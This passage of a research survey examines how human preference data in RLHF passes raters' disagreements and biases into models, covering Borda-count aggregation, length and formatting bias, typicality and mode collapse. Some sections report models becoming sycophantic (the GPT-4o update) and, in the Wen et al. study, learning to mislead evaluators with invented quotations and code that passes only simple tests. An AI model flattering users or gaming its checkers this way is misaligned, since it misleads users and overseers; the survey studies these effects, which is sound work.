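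*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more serious example. An imaginary company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These high-income customers prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but students who need the grant may never learn how they could afford college.

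A reward model can recover some of the lost information about how strongly raters feel, because raters with weak preferences choose less consistently. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the 60% who like joke A by one unit pick it only 73% of the time, while the 40% who like joke B by five units pick B 99% of the time. B then wins 56% of the comparisons, and the reward model ranks the jokes correctly by average enjoyment. But this works only while the majority's preference is weak. If the majority like A by three units, they pick it 95% of the time, and A wins 57% of comparisons whether the minority like B by ten units or by a thousand.

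Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average benefit can be lost as a result. They put each person's benefit on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. If someone facing the largest possible difference in benefit picks the better option 99.3% of the time, no method with one comparison from each person can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average benefit.

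Their proof relies on a case where every comparison splits evenly. Imagine that joke A gives about 2.5% of people a full unit of enjoyment and everyone else nothing. A hundred other jokes each give those few people nothing and everyone else a hundredth of a unit. When A is compared with another joke, the people who love A almost always pick it, and everyone else chooses nearly at random with a slight lean against it, so the votes split 50–50. The other jokes also split 50–50 against each other. A provides about 2.5 times as much average enjoyment as any other joke, but the data doesn't distinguish it from the rest.

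RLHF has a weaker guarantee than the best methods, and Gölz and colleagues show that limiting how far the policy can move from the starting model can make RLHF's worst case far worse. However, both results describe worst cases and assume that we can compare one person's enjoyment with another's.

### Why pooled training works like an election

When there are more than two outputs, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks them by Borda count, a long-established voting rule. An output's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the alternatives:

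Borda count of A = average, over every alternative B, of P(A preferred to B)

The result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn equally often, and a reward model that can give each output any score. Training raises an output's score if the model predicts too few wins for it and lowers the score if the model predicts too many. When training settles, each output's total predicted wins against all its opponents equal its actual wins. Since a higher score always means more predicted wins, the output with more actual wins must have the higher score.

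This is harmless if disagreement is random error that is independent across outputs and of the same kind for each. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. Groups with opposite tastes usually break that condition, because people who like A more than average tend to like B less than average.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) reports that DPO, which trains the language model directly on comparisons, also follows the Borda count. Its example, in which three equally large groups read summaries of different lengths, shows how this can promote a mediocre answer.

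| Summary | Benefit to group 1 | Benefit to group 2 | Benefit to group 3 | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average benefit but the highest Borda count. Two of the three groups lean towards it in each comparison, and the remaining group's strong preference counts for little more than a weak one. It wins only 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative. If β is 0.1 and the three summaries start out equally likely, a policy trained on these comparisons would produce the medium summary about 36% of the time, while one trained on average benefit would produce it less than 2% of the time.

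The winner can also depend on which other replies are in the dataset. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups of equal size judge three replies. Raising the third reply's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even though no rater's opinion of them has changed. The replies in a preference dataset usually come from whichever models the developer was using, so this effect has little to do with what raters want.

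Borda voting also gives people a reason to vote dishonestly. A rater who likes joke A best and joke C almost as much can help A by choosing worse jokes over C. There is little reason to think paid raters do this often, but people who care how a chatbot answers political questions might.

### Can a reward model recognise a split verdict?

As Fang and colleagues point out, the Bradley-Terry formula can represent disagreement only as a smaller score gap. A gap of zero could mean that nobody has a preference or that half of people love A and half love B. Under the formula, full agreement should produce a large gap and an even split should produce none. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a pooled reward model can't distinguish these two cases. The formula doesn't imply this, but trained reward models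 may still fail to make the distinction.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets whose disagreements they had classified. They trained some reward models on majority or averaged labels and others on every rater's judgement, all based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then evaluated the models on 500 new examples from each dataset.

Some of the models learned to predict the scores that HelpSteer2's raters gave on a five-point scale. When such a model was trained on combined labels, its scores for two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points if raters agreed on which was better, 1.34 points if they had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 points if most called the pair a tie. The model therefore scored pairs that strongly divided raters more like clear wins than like ties.

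The researchers tested whether a small gap predicts that people will disagree. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a model shows a smaller gap on a strongly divided pair than on one that isn't strongly divided. Guessing gives 0.50. Standard reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, although they predicted individual preferences correctly 65% to 68% of the time. Strongly divided pairs are a small share of both datasets, so a test of 500 examples probably contained fewer than 80 of them. The models therefore seem to have done no better than chance, and the scores below 0.50 don't show that they were reliably wrong.

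On MultiPref, training on every judgement mainly lowered the Bradley-Terry model's confidence across all pairs, although it should have helped, because the votes on a divided pair pull the score gap in both directions. The model's average confidence in the winning reply fell from 79% to 67% where raters agreed on a winner, and from 66% to 58% where they agreed on a tie. One possible explanation is that replies that divide people often differ greatly in length or style, and the model treats a big difference between replies as a big difference in quality. Reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict a spread of opinions did better, scoring 0.58 to 0.65, but still missed many divided pairs.

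These models were small by 2026 standards, but size alone didn't solve the problem at the time. A 27-billion-parameter reward model, among the best available when the researchers ran their tests, gave the reply it scored higher an average 76% chance of winning on pairs that raters had mostly called ties.

Disagreement can also come from the instructions. Anthropic collected one set of comparisons by asking raters which reply was more helpful and another by asking which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

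| Training data | Preferred the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model was trained without a record of which question each rater had answered, so it learned a compromise. It kept most of the helpfulness but scored the harmful reply higher for a quarter of the jailbreaks. No rater had asked for that balance, and recording which instruction applied to each comparison would have let the developer choose a different balance.

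### When several answers are acceptable

A comparison produces a winner even when the rater would be happy with either reply. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined what this leaves out by showing 20 people in Malaysia prompts on topics such as religion, language and work, each with three AI-written replies. Participants marked each reply as acceptable or not, and could accept all three or none.

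Three people judged the replies to each of the 107 prompts. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two replies were acceptable to a majority of the raters. Chua and colleagues argue that training towards a single winner would discard the other acceptable replies, some of which reflect a different but valid point of view. Their example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

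The 79% figure is weaker evidence of differing points of view than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the replies they read. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved replies. The result therefore shows that people found most replies acceptable, but not that different groups accepted different ones. The researchers also assigned prompts without regard to participants' backgrounds, and 20 people are too few to compare Malaysia's communities.

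They also report that the replies labelled A would win on 57 prompts, those labelled B on 36 and those labelled C on 14, although B had the most acceptances overall. But on 44 prompts, two or more replies tied for the top spot, so these totals depend heavily on how ties are broken. We would expect such lopsided totals if ties went to whichever letter came first.

Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and a real one would give a close second a slightly lower score rather than discard it. How often the language model still produced that reply would depend on later training. Their more convincing point is that a forced choice between two replies can't record when a participant accepts more than one reply to a prompt, which happened in 70% of cases.

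### Why a product still needs a default

When a chatbot knows nothing about the person asking for a dentist joke and can give only one reply, it has the best chance of pleasing them if it tells the joke most people prefer. If 60% of people prefer joke A and 40% prefer joke B, telling A every time gives 60% of people their favourite. Telling each joke half the time gives 50% their favourite, and matching the raters' 58–42 split gives about 52%.

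Shirali and colleagues accept that a developer who can't tell users apart needs one policy for everyone. They add that a single policy may be better even when the developer can tell them apart, if a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. They argue for maximising average benefit, but anonymous comparisons don't reveal it, and people could exaggerate if asked how strong their preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Counting each choice equally at least avoids that danger.

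Following the majority's taste is easiest to defend when the stakes are small and similar for everyone, and when people in the minority can easily ask for something else. Reply length is a good example, since a user who wants a shorter answer can say so. The Pell Grant example meets neither condition, because the minority loses far more than the majority gains, and a student who has never heard of the grant can't ask about it. Majority preference also doesn't settle questions of fact, since most raters can choose the wrong answer.

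It also matters whether the same people are in the minority each time. Suppose a chatbot makes ten choices of style, each favoured by 60% of users. If users' preferences on each choice are independent of their preferences on the others, about five users in six get what they prefer on at least half of the choices. If the same 40% are in the minority every time, they never get what they prefer. The developer can't distinguish these cases from the pooled comparisons without a record of who made each judgement.

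A developer can also deliberately choose a default, such as asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous or refusing when some raters think the model should. Common tests may penalise these defaults. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, that their reward model predicted would be most divisive. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. In six other cases a model asked what the user meant, and it lost five times.

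## How do raters' biases pass into the trained model?

Disagreement among raters shows up in the data as split votes, but a bias that most raters share looks the same as a real difference in quality, so training rewards both in the same way. Such a bias is usually a response to a feature of the text that sways raters whether or not it makes the text better, and the most familiar such feature is length.

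Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good replies 55% of the time. Their leaning reaches the trained model in four steps:

1. Raters share the leaning, perhaps because longer replies are often more thorough or because they are skimming.
2. The labels carry it. Each label records which reply won but gives no reason, so a win for length looks like a win for accuracy.
3. The reward model scores the cue. It learns to score the longer reply higher by ln(55/45), or 0.20, and does the same for prompts that no rater has seen.
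4. The policy produces more of the cue. If β is 0.1, a gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds of the longer reply by 7.4. A model that used to give each reply half the time now gives the longer one 88% of the time.

The policy can also take a bias beyond anything the raters compared. If they saw only replies of 200 and 300 words, and the reward model adds another 0.20 for every further 100 words, training multiplies the odds of a 500-word reply against a 200-word one by about 400, though no rater asked for 500 words. Training can extend other biases in the same way, including typicality bias, which is a preference for familiar text, and a leaning found in only one group of raters.

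Collecting more judgements only makes the reward model learn the bias more reliably. If raters favour one kind of answer 55% of the time, a sample of 100 judgements could easily show a rate anywhere from 45% to 65%, but with 10,000 judgements the range narrows to 54–56%.

### When training strengthens a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes an unwanted behaviour more common. Their example is sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(score/β), so for a prompt that contains a false belief

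new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average exp(score/β) of agreeing replies) / (average exp(score/β) of correcting replies)

where both averages are over the starting model's own replies. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, a biased reward has little to work on. An agreement rate of 0.1% multiplied by 7.4 is still under 1%.

The formula also means that average scores can mislead a developer. Suppose every correcting reply scores 0.3, while 95% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 5% score 2, so that agreeing replies average only 0.1. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, it agrees 49% of the time after training at a β of 1, but 67% at a β of 0.5 and almost always at a β of 0.1. This happens because a lower β means stronger optimisation, which shifts the model further towards the few agreeing replies that score 2.

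### Length and formatting

The most direct measurements of length bias come from *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026). It used MultiPref, the dataset of chat replies discussed in earlier sections, because MultiPref records who made each judgement. Excluding ties left 30,847 judgements by 227 raters. When one reply had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time. Replies with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, also won about 73% of the time against unformatted ones.

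The researchers trained two models on these judgements with DPO, and the models' replies became 33% and 22% longer. They then tried a variant called bias-adjusted DPO, or BA-DPO, which gives each rater k a number θₖ for how much that rater favours a cue the developer has named. If only reply A has the cue, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ))]

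Training fits a number θₖ for each rater k together with the policy. When a rater who likes long replies chooses a long one, θₖ accounts for part of the choice, so the policy learns less from it than when the same rater chooses a short one.

| Model | Training | Average reply (tokens) | Extra accuracy on pairs that differ in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Before DPO | 289 | – |
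| 0.5 billion parameters | DPO | 385 | 12.6 points |
| 0.5 billion parameters | BA-DPO | 335 | 0.1 points |
| 8 billion parameters | Before DPO | 310 | – |
| 8 billion parameters | DPO | 378 | 9.5 points |
| 8 billion parameters | BA-DPO | 347 | 4.6 points |

The last column shows how much better the trained model predicted raters' choices when the two replies differed in length than when they didn't. A large figure suggests that the model relies on length. But even an unbiased model might score above zero, because raters may choose some longer replies for being more thorough, and the model would predict those choices well too.

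Ferrara and colleagues prove that no one can tell from votes alone how much of the preference for length is bias. If every rater's bias towards length (θₖ) rose by one unit and the true value of length fell by one unit, every vote would be exactly as likely as before. Developers can learn from the votes which raters favour length more than others, but they have to decide for themselves how much length the model should produce. By default, BA-DPO is designed to keep a cue such as length at its rate in the starting model, along with any bias that model already has.

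The researchers tested the method on a bias they had planted themselves, so that the right answer was known. They added signatures to existing AI replies, using first names that suggest a gender and a race, and simulated 60 raters who favoured women's names and names associated with Black Americans. Given two equally good replies, a typical simulated rater chose the one with a favoured name about 73% of the time. The starting models used each kind of name roughly half the time. After DPO, they used the favoured names 96% to 99% of the time. BA-DPO removed between 81% and 95% of that shift.

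This is strong evidence that preference training alone can turn a moderate leaning into a near-universal habit, because a signature doesn't make an answer better and the models started out balanced. The evidence for BA-DPO as a remedy is weaker, because the simulated raters voted according to the same formula that the method assumes, and the researchers specified which cues to look for. When they named only one of the two cues, the model kept its bias towards the other.

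Raters favoured Markdown as strongly as length, but DPO raised the smaller model's use of it only from 58% to 62%, which is within the margin of error. That measure adjusts for length, so it excludes extra formatting that came with longer replies. DPO models still predicted raters' choices almost seven points better when the replies differed in formatting, so they had learned the preference without formatting their own replies much more. The strength of a bias in the labels therefore doesn't reliably predict how much the model's behaviour will change.

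Correcting one cue can also push a model towards another. A method for shortening answers, used at its published strength, cut the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens and raised its use of Markdown to 70%.

### Agreement with the user

On 28 April 2025 OpenAI began to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had finished releasing the update three days earlier. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

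OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse.

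OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because some of them relied on the same kind of judgement as the training. If people reward flattery in both, a more flattering model will look like an improvement. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users had reacted well.

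OpenAI's update is the best-known real example of feedback changing a model's behaviour, but it doesn't isolate feedback as the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Users rating answers to their own questions may also respond to flattery more than paid raters who judge a stranger's conversation.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how far three sets of human judgements favour replies that agree with the user. The sets were HH-RLHF, with raters' choices collected by Anthropic; Chatbot Arena, with votes by visitors to a public website; and Community Alignment, with choices by raters in five countries. An AI grader scored how agreeable each reply was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched the majority of three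 human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

| Dataset | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. They think this undermines the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter people.

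That conclusion fits Community Alignment well but Chatbot Arena poorly. Chatbot Arena users favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points when they had made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, compared with 14.2 points when they had made valid factual claims. For the same kind of invalid claim, HH-RLHF raters favoured the more agreeable reply by 3.4 points, and Community Alignment raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

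A weak preference in the data can also have a large effect after training. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. If a reward model applied that average to every prompt, a β of 0.1 would turn it into odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the more agreeable reply. A good reward model would distinguish valid claims from invalid ones and apply the preference more selectively. The study can't show which happens, because it examined the labels without training a model on them.

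Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the models. On about 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsing replies had the higher average score.

The reward models therefore favoured the truth on most prompts, but optimisation made the exceptions worse. The researchers generated several replies to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Considering more replies made the chosen one more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and more truthful on the rest. Whether RLHF makes a model more sycophantic overall depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the raters.

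They also suggest, without testing it, that sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the replies, since raters may favour replies that match their own mistakes. The high figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where visitors judge replies to their own prompts, is consistent with this. But the three datasets also differ in many other ways, including the questions people asked.

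### Confident and persuasive errors

Raters can also reward an answer for looking right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues cite research by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo as evidence that people approve flawed replies that sound assertive. They then test whether training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot.

In one task, a model answered a question about a long text and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and 10 students had ten minutes to check it. After training, the model was right hardly more often, but people approved many more of its wrong outputs.

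| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model trained on human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and their arguments contradicted themselves less often. The models' programs were harder to read but passed the students' simple tests. The students spent slightly longer checking these programs, so laziness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

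However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) argues that the study had serious flaws. The code cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model was given none of the text. The policy usually lacked the information to answer correctly and the reward model lacked the information to check the answer, so training could reward little except persuasive argument.

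Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used Chatbot Arena votes, with a newer model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but their experiments suggest something else also mattered. When they cut the text again and kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell.

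They didn't repeat the study with human judges or rerun the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The original results are therefore reasonable evidence that a model becomes more persuasive when its answers are rewarded without a way to check the facts, but poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. A hurried rater may also be unable to check the facts, even with the full text.

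### Lists, jargon and padding

Comparing ordinary replies can't show whether a reward model gives higher scores for a cue, such as jargon, or for something that tends to accompany it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore used an AI model to rewrite replies, creating pairs that differed mainly in one cue. To add jargon, for example, the AI model turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

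The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time and the padded version higher 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with people on only about 15% of the list pairs, because people liked the lists too. But on pairs that differed in jargon or vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two replies used jargon, that reply was preferred 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. A reward model can lower its loss by relying on even a slight pattern like this. On the rewritten pairs, the cues' correlation averaged +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

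If people slightly disliked the cues in this test, the reward models didn't simply copy their taste. Perhaps jargon accompanied better answers in the training data, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself. The training data also mixed human judgements with preferences that AI models had helped create, so human raters may not have been the source of the pattern.

### Stereotypes in jokes

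A biased measure of funniness could teach a model to rely on offensive jokes. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 10,000 harmless opening lines from Reddit jokes that had originally ended in a stereotype, and asked for punchlines. They scored the results with a model trained to predict Reddit votes.

The researchers generated five punchlines for each opening line and kept the one with the highest score. Among the jokes they kept, those with strong stereotypes scored up to 7% higher than those without, and toxic jokes scored about 6% higher. The difference was larger for some models, reaching 20% for toxicity. A separate AI judge rated 81% of strongly stereotypical jokes as hilarious, compared with 69% of jokes without stereotypes.

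Dogra and colleagues speculate that the scorer may have learned this preference from Reddit users. The earlier SemEval results suggest that people who vote on Reddit jokes may not share the tastes of a chatbot's users.

To compare the scorer with people, the researchers used an existing set of AI-written satirical headlines that humans had rated. For all three models that wrote the headlines, those rated funny contained stereotypes more often than those rated unfunny. For GPT-4, the rates were 20.5% and 9.1%. But the percentages imply only about 275 headlines across the three models, with stereotypes in roughly 25 of 117 funny ones and 21 of 158 unfunny ones, so the difference could be due to chance. For toxicity, the direction of the difference varied by model.

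The study shows that the scorer is biased, but not that the bias passes into a trained model, because nobody trained a joke-writing model on these scores. Even without such training, the stereotype detector flagged 55% of the punchlines that models wrote without a comedian's persona. When the researchers asked two models not to be offensive, the share of jokes with stereotypes fell from about 61% to 52% in one and 44% in the other, while the share of toxic jokes hardly changed. The detectors are imprecise, though. One flagged 71% of jokes as toxic and another flagged only 35%.

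### Other possible sources

A trait in a finished model may come from the text it first learned to predict, from example answers or from AI feedback, rather than from human raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three AI judges chose the sycophantic version of a reply about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A developer who replaced human raters with those judges could make its model more sycophantic.

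AI judges can also pick up a bias from their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write grading rules for desirable values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One set of rules rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 such values, the researchers trained a small model with rules that promoted the value, and again with rules that promoted its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the rules promoted the values and 36.9% when they promoted the opposites. The researchers had chosen values that were likely to cause trouble, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

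A model's behaviour can change without further training. In one experiment, placing a description of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

Comparing the same model before and after preference training rules out its original training text as the only cause of a change. But this comparison can underestimate the raters' influence. Before applying DPO, Ferrara and colleagues trained their starting models on the replies most raters had chosen. If those replies were longer than average, the starting models already had some of the length bias, and the table shows only the increase that DPO added.

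A before-and-after comparison also can't show whether a bias came from the raters or the reward model, which may carry over biases from the language model it started as. A stricter experiment would keep the prompts, replies and starting model the same and change only the labels. One version would use human choices, another would use AI choices, and a third would use human choices balanced so that replies with the cue win half the time. If the trait grows with the first set of labels but not the third, the human preference for the cue is the likely cause.

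The same approach could help explain why chatbots use words such as "delve" so often. Researchers would count the word in the original training text, the example answers, and the chosen and rejected replies, then in the model's output before and after preference training. If the word is already common in the output before preference training, raters' choices can't be the only cause. If it becomes common only afterwards, and appears more often in chosen replies than in rejected ones, raters' choices are a plausible cause. Researchers could test this by retraining the model on data in which the word is equally common in chosen and rejected replies.

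## Do human raters make a model's output less varied?

Researchers say a trained model shows mode collapse when it gives a few similar answers where many would do. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) opens with the example of a model that was repeatedly asked for a joke about coffee and kept answering, "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!"

In 2023 Jentzsch and Kersting collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT and found that more than 90% were the same 25 jokes. Much newer models still repeat themselves. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from one model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average, about the rate expected if names were drawn at random from 14 equally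 common ones. Elara and Elias were among the most common names. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when they asked for a random city.

Raising the temperature, a setting in most models that makes unlikely words more probable, doesn't solve the problem. In tests of 14 models, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that good unusual words are mixed in with bad ones among the model's low-ranked options, so a higher temperature adds nonsense along with variety.

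### How a taste for the familiar could narrow a model

Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute much of the loss of variety to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer the more familiar and predictable of equally good texts. They base this on psychological research showing that people come to like what they encounter often, and that easy-to-read text seems truer and better. A rater choosing between two equally funny jokes may therefore prefer the one that sounds more like a joke they already know.

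The starting model learned from a vast amount of text, so the probability it gives to an output is a rough measure of how typical that output is. If y is an output, π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model and q(y) is its true quality, the proposed reward is

r(y) = q(y) + α × log π₀(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. The next step is to work out what training on this reward does. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of the rule for the best policy that earlier sections used. Making an output slightly more likely gains its reward r(y) but costs β × [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] in KL penalty, where π(y) is the output's probability under the new policy. At the best policy, the gain minus the cost is the same for every output, because otherwise moving some probability from one output to another would help. It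 follows that

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + constant

Substituting the biased reward gives

log π(y) = (1 + α/β) × log π₀(y) + q(y)/β + constant

Among equally good outputs, q(y)/β is the same for all and drops out, which leaves

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β)

Suppose three jokes are equally funny, α is 0.2 and β is 0.1. The power is then 3.

| Joke | Probability before training | Cubed | Probability after training |
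|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

The chance that two users hear the same joke rises from 38% to 64%. If β were 0.02, the power would be 11 and the model would tell joke A more than 99% of the time. Without the bias, α would be zero, the power would be 1 and the jokes would keep their original shares.

### Testing raters for typicality bias

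To measure α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the more typical reply tended to get the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A reply that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had about a 59% chance of scoring higher.

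This is good evidence that raters score typical replies higher, but weaker evidence of bias. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity or completeness, and clear replies are often predictable. Length may also explain some of the preference. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) scored stories for predictability in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* and found that the opening words are the hardest to predict, so a short text can look unusual merely because it is short. Raters who prefer long replies could therefore appear to prefer typical ones. The HelpSteer analysis adjusts for correctness but not for length.

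The formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, but the HelpSteer estimate of α, 0.57, uses the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). For jokes of 20 tokens each, α therefore has to be divided by 20 before it goes into the formula. With a β of 0.1, the power is then about 1.3, and joke A's share rises from 50% to 55%. Without the division, the power would be 6.7 and the share would rise to 97%.

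The measured bias could still change a model's style a great deal. Suppose a model gives plain and unusual replies equally often, and the plain ones are one standard deviation more predictable per token. Ideal training at a β of 0.1 would multiply the odds of a plain reply by about 33. The HelpSteer result therefore explains bland writing better than it explains a model that keeps telling one particular joke.

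AI judges seem to have the same leaning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and used probabilities from five models to check how often the preferred reply was the more probable one.

| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred reply was more probable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | People | 52–56% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56–61% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 58–60% |
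| Skywork Preference | A mixture | 59–62% |

They present all four as evidence about human raters, although GPT-4 made the choices in one. That test doesn't hold correctness constant, so some of the preferred replies may have been better. GPT-4 may also have learned the bias from people, since OpenAI trained it partly on human feedback. Either way, the results give developers little reason to expect that replacing raters with an AI judge would remove the bias.

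### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no new training. The user asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and a probability for each. They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, while a model asked for a set with probabilities gives a typical spread of jokes.

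For example, when they asked one model to name a US state, the answer was California 95% of the time. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list states with a probability for each, the probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text.

They then compared three ways of asking models for poems, stories and jokes. The scores below are averages across models on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means the outputs differ more in meaning.

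| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list achieved almost nine-tenths of the improvement in variety that came from asking for a list with probabilities (verbalized sampling). Human ratings of variety on a four-point scale followed a similar pattern, at 1.83 for single jokes, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. The probabilities mattered more for stories, which people rated 2.74 for single answers, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities.

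A later comparison found no general advantage. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) prompted Llama 8B and GPT-4o to list every answer they could, with and without probabilities. It scored the results by adding up the quality of all the distinct answers and dividing the total by the best possible score. The table shows the results for 50 answers.

| Model | Questions | Plain list | List with probabilities |
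|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Fixed set of answers | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o | Fixed set of answers | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| Llama 8B | Open-ended | 10.0% | 9.2% |
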